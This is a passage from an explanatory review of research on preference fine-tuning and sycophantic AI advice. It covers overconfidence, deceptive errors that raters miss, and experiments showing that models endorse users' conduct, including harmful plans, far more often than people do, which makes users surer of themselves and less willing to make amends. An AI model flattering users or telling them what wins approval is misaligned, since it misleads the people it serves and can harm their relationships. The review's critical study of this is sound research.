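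Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, which are much less capable than the assistants most people use. Commercial developers also combine preferences with rewards for correctness and other signals, in proportions they don't publish. The "preferences" used to train recent open models often don't come from people. Blank and colleagues report that OLMo 3's preference data consist mainly of pairs that GPT judged, apart from the pairs that favour a large model's answer over a small one's. The stage-by-stage results therefore show what training on comparisons can do, but they are only indirect evidence of what training on people's choices does.

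The effects of preference fine-tuning on truthfulness and refusals already differ in direction between small models trained on different data, so the direction is unlikely to carry over to ChatGPT or Claude. We can't infer from Li and colleagues' results that preference fine-tuning makes these assistants less truthful, or from the gains in Tülu 3.1 that it makes them more accurate.

Overconfidence is more likely to be a general effect, because it follows from optimising a reward that does not penalise excessive certainty. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that post-trained models were often overconfident. More accurate models were not consistently better calibrated. Developers can still reduce overconfidence with further training. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its method reduced OLMo 2 7B's calibration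 error on unfamiliar tasks to 0.064, compared with 0.120 for a standard adjustment made after training, while accuracy rose from 66 to 71 per cent.

Larger models' errors also seem harder to catch. DeepSeek-V3, a large model, answered 83 per cent of Zhu and colleagues' general knowledge questions correctly. When it was wrong, raters who saw its explanations caught 5 per cent of the deceptive errors and 28 per cent of the obvious ones. For the much smaller Tülu 3.1, raters caught 32 per cent and 84 per cent. But these models differ in far more than their preference training, and the pattern has exceptions. Raters caught about four-fifths of Llama 4 Maverick's errors on competition mathematics, where it was right 90 per cent of the time.

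## What flattering advice does to the people who prefer it

People often ask assistants personal questions, such as whether they were wrong to leave their brother off a guest list, that have no solution to check the answer against, as a mathematics problem does. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI. The study measured how often assistants side with the user on personal matters and how this affects the people who ask.

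### How often eleven models took the user's side

The researchers gave the models three sets of text, taken almost entirely from Reddit, a discussion site:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a human answer. Nearly all the answers were highly rated Reddit replies, and 39 came from professional columnists.
- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose posts whose top comment said that the writer had.
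- 6,560 sentences in which someone mentions doing or planning something potentially harmful, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document.

They tested the models between March and August 2025. GPT-5 was the newest, and the others included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven open models. For the first and third sets, GPT-4o then labelled each reply according to whether it explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned, explicitly declined to endorse it, endorsed it only by implication, or was neutral. Two human annotators agreed on just 49 per cent of replies when they used all four labels, but on 84 per cent when they used only the two explicit ones. The researchers therefore based their main measure on explicit replies:

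$$\text{endorsement rate} = \frac{\text{explicit endorsements}}{\text{explicit endorsements} + \text{explicit non-endorsements}}$$

On the advice requests, the endorsement rate was 39 per cent for the human answers and between 77 and 94 per cent for the models. On the quarrels, where the models had to give a one-word verdict, they cleared the user in 51 per cent of cases on average. On the harmful statements, their endorsement rate averaged 47 per cent and ranged from 22 per cent for a Qwen model to 71 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.

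### What the figure of 49 means

The abstract says that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", but this figure is a difference in percentage points. On advice requests, the models' average endorsement rate was 87 per cent and the human rate was 39 per cent, a gap of 48 points. A relative increase of 49 per cent would have put the models' rate at about 58 per cent (39 × 1.49). The models' actual rate was more than twice the human rate.

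The body of the article gives 48 for the advice requests and doesn't explain the 49. The 49 may be the rounded average (48.7) of the results for the three sets (48, 51 and 47). If so, the comparison "with humans" includes the harmful statements, for which there were no human answers.

The endorsement rate also leaves out most of the replies. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) listed the counts for each model in a preprint with the same title, so it is possible to work out what happened across all the replies to the advice requests:

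| Reply | People | Average of the eleven models |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly endorsed the user's action | 12% | 25% |
| Explicitly declined to endorse it | 19% | 3% |
| Implicit or neutral | 68% | 72% |

On this count, the gap in open endorsement is 13 points, and two of the models endorsed users about as rarely as people did. The gap in objections is larger, with people openly objecting in about one answer in five and the models in about one in thirty. Some of that difference may come from Reddit, where a blunt reply can attract votes that a tactful one would not.

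The 51 per cent figure for quarrels also needs careful reading. The researchers kept only posts in which the crowd had blamed the writer, so the human rate is zero by design, and a model that chose verdicts at random would clear half the users. Separating a bias towards users from poor judgement would also require the models' verdicts on posts where the crowd sided with the writer. On the harmful statements, the models explicitly endorsed about 10 per cent of the full set and objected to about 12 per cent. Some of those statements were mild, such as one in which the writer says that since they don't have to do anything, they won't.

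### Two answers to the same quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum, such as one in which a man staying with his brother tells his family that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. The crowd had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had not. The researchers used GPT-4o's approving replies as the sycophantic version and had it rewrite them in the same style, following the crowd's argument, for the other version.

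In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight turns. Half talked to a version told to treat their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other half to one told to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both versions were polite and empathic.

The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after the sycophantic version. Trust is measured from 0 to 7 and everything else from 1 to 7. Brackets give 95 per cent ranges.

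| Outcome | Imagined quarrel (first experiment, 804 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to apologise, make amends or change | −1.45 | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Quality of the reply | +0.42 | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Trust in the model's ability | +0.27 | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Trust in the model's morals | +0.29 | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
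| Likelihood of using it again | +0.54 | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

For people's own conflicts, the ranges imply an effect of roughly 0.6 standard deviations on the belief that they were right and 0.25 on willingness to repair the relationship. The second experiment, with 801 people, again used imagined quarrels and found effects of +1.53 and −1.03 on the same two measures. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants rated replies attributed to a person more highly, but both kinds influenced them about equally.

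A friendlier tone didn't change sycophancy's effect on people's judgement of the quarrel either, but it did change the effect on their trust in the model. By the preprint's estimates, sycophancy raised trust in the model's morals by 0.61 points when the replies sounded formal, but not when they sounded chatty.

Participants in the imagined quarrels also wrote a message to the other person. About 75 per cent of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read a sycophantic one. The sycophantic version used in the third experiment seldom mentioned how the other person might see things, which may partly explain the difference. People did not seem to notice the slant. When they described the assistant in their own words, 7 per cent of those who had talked to the sycophantic version called it objective or unbiased, compared with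 8 per cent of those who had talked to the critical one.

### What a developer would see in the ratings

In the third experiment, the sycophantic version scored higher on quality, trust and people's intention to return. If one person were chosen at random from each group, the one who had talked to the sycophantic version would have given the higher quality rating about 59 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. A developer who saw only the ratings would probably call this an improvement, and couldn't tell from them that these users had also become surer of themselves and less willing to make amends.

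Immediate ratings therefore can't establish that an assistant serves its users' later interests, the last of the four senses of meeting expectations. This follows from even one clear case in which approval rises while something users may come to value falls, whether or not the two usually conflict. Ratings alone don't distinguish such a case from good advice, which can also get high ratings.

Cheng and colleagues write that training on immediate satisfaction has "likely already shifted" models towards appeasing users. Their experiments don't test this, because none involved training a model on these ratings or comparing a model before and after preference fine-tuning. The evidence from preference data and from successive training stages is more mixed than they suggest.

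The amount of harm the sycophantic replies did is also uncertain. Participants reported their intentions a few minutes after the conversation, and nobody checked whether they later apologised. Some of them may have had nothing to apologise for. In one of the imagined quarrels, a wealthy woman gives her cousin's 14-year-old daughter the same designer ring and purse as her own daughter, and the girl's mother is furious at being outdone. The crowd blamed the giver, but many reasonable people would not. The researchers chose quarrels on which GPT-4o disagreed with the crowd, so these may be unusually debatable.

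The standard is even weaker in the third experiment, because no one else had judged the participants' own conflicts and the researchers had deliberately sought ambiguous ones. If a participant had behaved well, the assistant that blamed them might have done more harm than the flattering one.

### Compared with a neutral assistant, or with none

Another problem is that the critical version was instructed to find users in the wrong, and few people use an assistant like that. The sycophantic version resembles real products more closely. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-5, given the same conversations without special instructions, endorsed users at rates close to the sycophantic version's. Participants' average rating of how right they were was about 5.2 after the sycophantic version and 4.2 after the critical one. If they would have rated themselves 5.0 before any conversation,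 most of that gap would come from the criticism. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison and explain that participants often took "neutral" replies as approval.

A later team built a neutral assistant by having a second model strip validating language from the replies. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 1,099 people discussed conflict scenarios with either that assistant or a sycophantic one. After a single conversation, the sycophantic assistant had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These outcomes differ from the certainty and willingness to apologise measured in the *Science* study, so the result doesn't overturn the earlier one. But it suggests that part of the earlier effect came from comparing the sycophantic assistant with one that took the other side.

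Conlon and Schwardmann included a group that had no AI. Their 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot for a few minutes or went straight to the decision. If agreeable advice pushes people further in the direction they already favour, those who leaned in opposite directions should end up further apart.

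Using an ordinary chatbot brought the two groups' decisions closer together. Without a chatbot, they differed by about 1.03 standard deviations. The chatbot reduced the difference by 0.22, or about a fifth, although 62 per cent of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning. Of 249 researchers who made predictions beforehand, 82 per cent expected the gap to widen. People who used the chatbot were also slightly more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann think that users got useful information from the arguments that did not support their leaning, and allowed for some bias in their favour.

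They also tested a chatbot prompted to be more sycophantic, which raised the share of supporting arguments to 77 per cent. The gap was then about the same as with no chatbot, so the extra sycophancy removed nearly all the moderating effect of ordinary advice but didn't make people's choices more polarised than if they had decided alone. This is consistent with the direction of the effect in *Science* but makes that effect look less alarming. However, deciding how to divide $3 is very different from defending one's conduct towards a sister, and people may take in opposing arguments more easily when their self-image isn't involved.

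The two studies also differ on whether people like flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants slightly disliked the extra sycophancy, but they were comparing it with an ordinary assistant that already agreed with them most of the time. In the *Science* study, the alternative was an assistant that told people they had behaved badly. People may want an assistant to take their side without wanting ever more praise from it.

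The information in flattering advice doesn't always make up for its slant. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. The default replies of a popular chatbot made them more confident but brought them no closer to the answer. Agreement may be especially harmful in this task, since someone with a wrong rule in mind needs to hear about cases that don't fit it.

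### After several weeks

One conversation reveals little about people who ask an assistant for advice every few days. In the longest part of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Those with an assistant had twelve conversations over three weeks about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support was most likely to matter.

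Users of the sycophantic assistant were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7, or 0.20 standard deviations). The researchers had listed this outcome in advance as exploratory. The sycophantic assistant also brought people 0.37 points closer, on a seven-point scale, to preferring AI over friends and family for advice. But the researchers found no significant difference in time spent with others, intellectual humility, how well people felt understood by those around them, mood or general wellbeing.

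Throughout the three weeks, people found the sycophantic assistant more helpful than the neutral one and felt better after talking to it. They also felt increasingly understood by it. A developer that asked for ratings after three weeks would still have chosen the sycophantic version.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* reports a month-long British trial of warm, relationship-seeking models, in which most of the warm models' early advantage in appeal disappeared. The researchers conclude that short-term preferences of the kind used in training overestimate how much people will approve of such behaviour in the long run. Moderately warm models were more popular than the warmest and were the most popular overall, but users of the warm models were about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended. Warmth is not the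 same as sycophancy, so this trial is only indirect evidence about flattering advice.

### Telling people that the assistant flatters

If people rate flattery highly because they mistake it for an honest opinion, a warning might change both how they rate it and how it affects them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,610 people, using the sycophantic instructions and the kinds of personal conflict from the *Science* study. Some participants saw no label, while others saw a banner throughout the conversation saying that the chatbot was AI, that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that it might do so and that this had been shown to harm relationships and wellbeing.

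The label that mentioned only AI had no detectable effect. The two stronger labels reduced trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and made people a little less likely to want to use it again. They didn't reliably change people's belief that they were in the right or their willingness to make amends. The estimates don't rule out a small benefit, since the stronger labels could have reduced people's certainty that they were in the right by up to about 0.2 standard deviations.

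Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the advice's influence may come from users feeling understood and cared for, which the labels did not reduce. A developer that added such a label could therefore see trust fall to a more sensible level and think the problem was solved, while users still followed the advice much as before.
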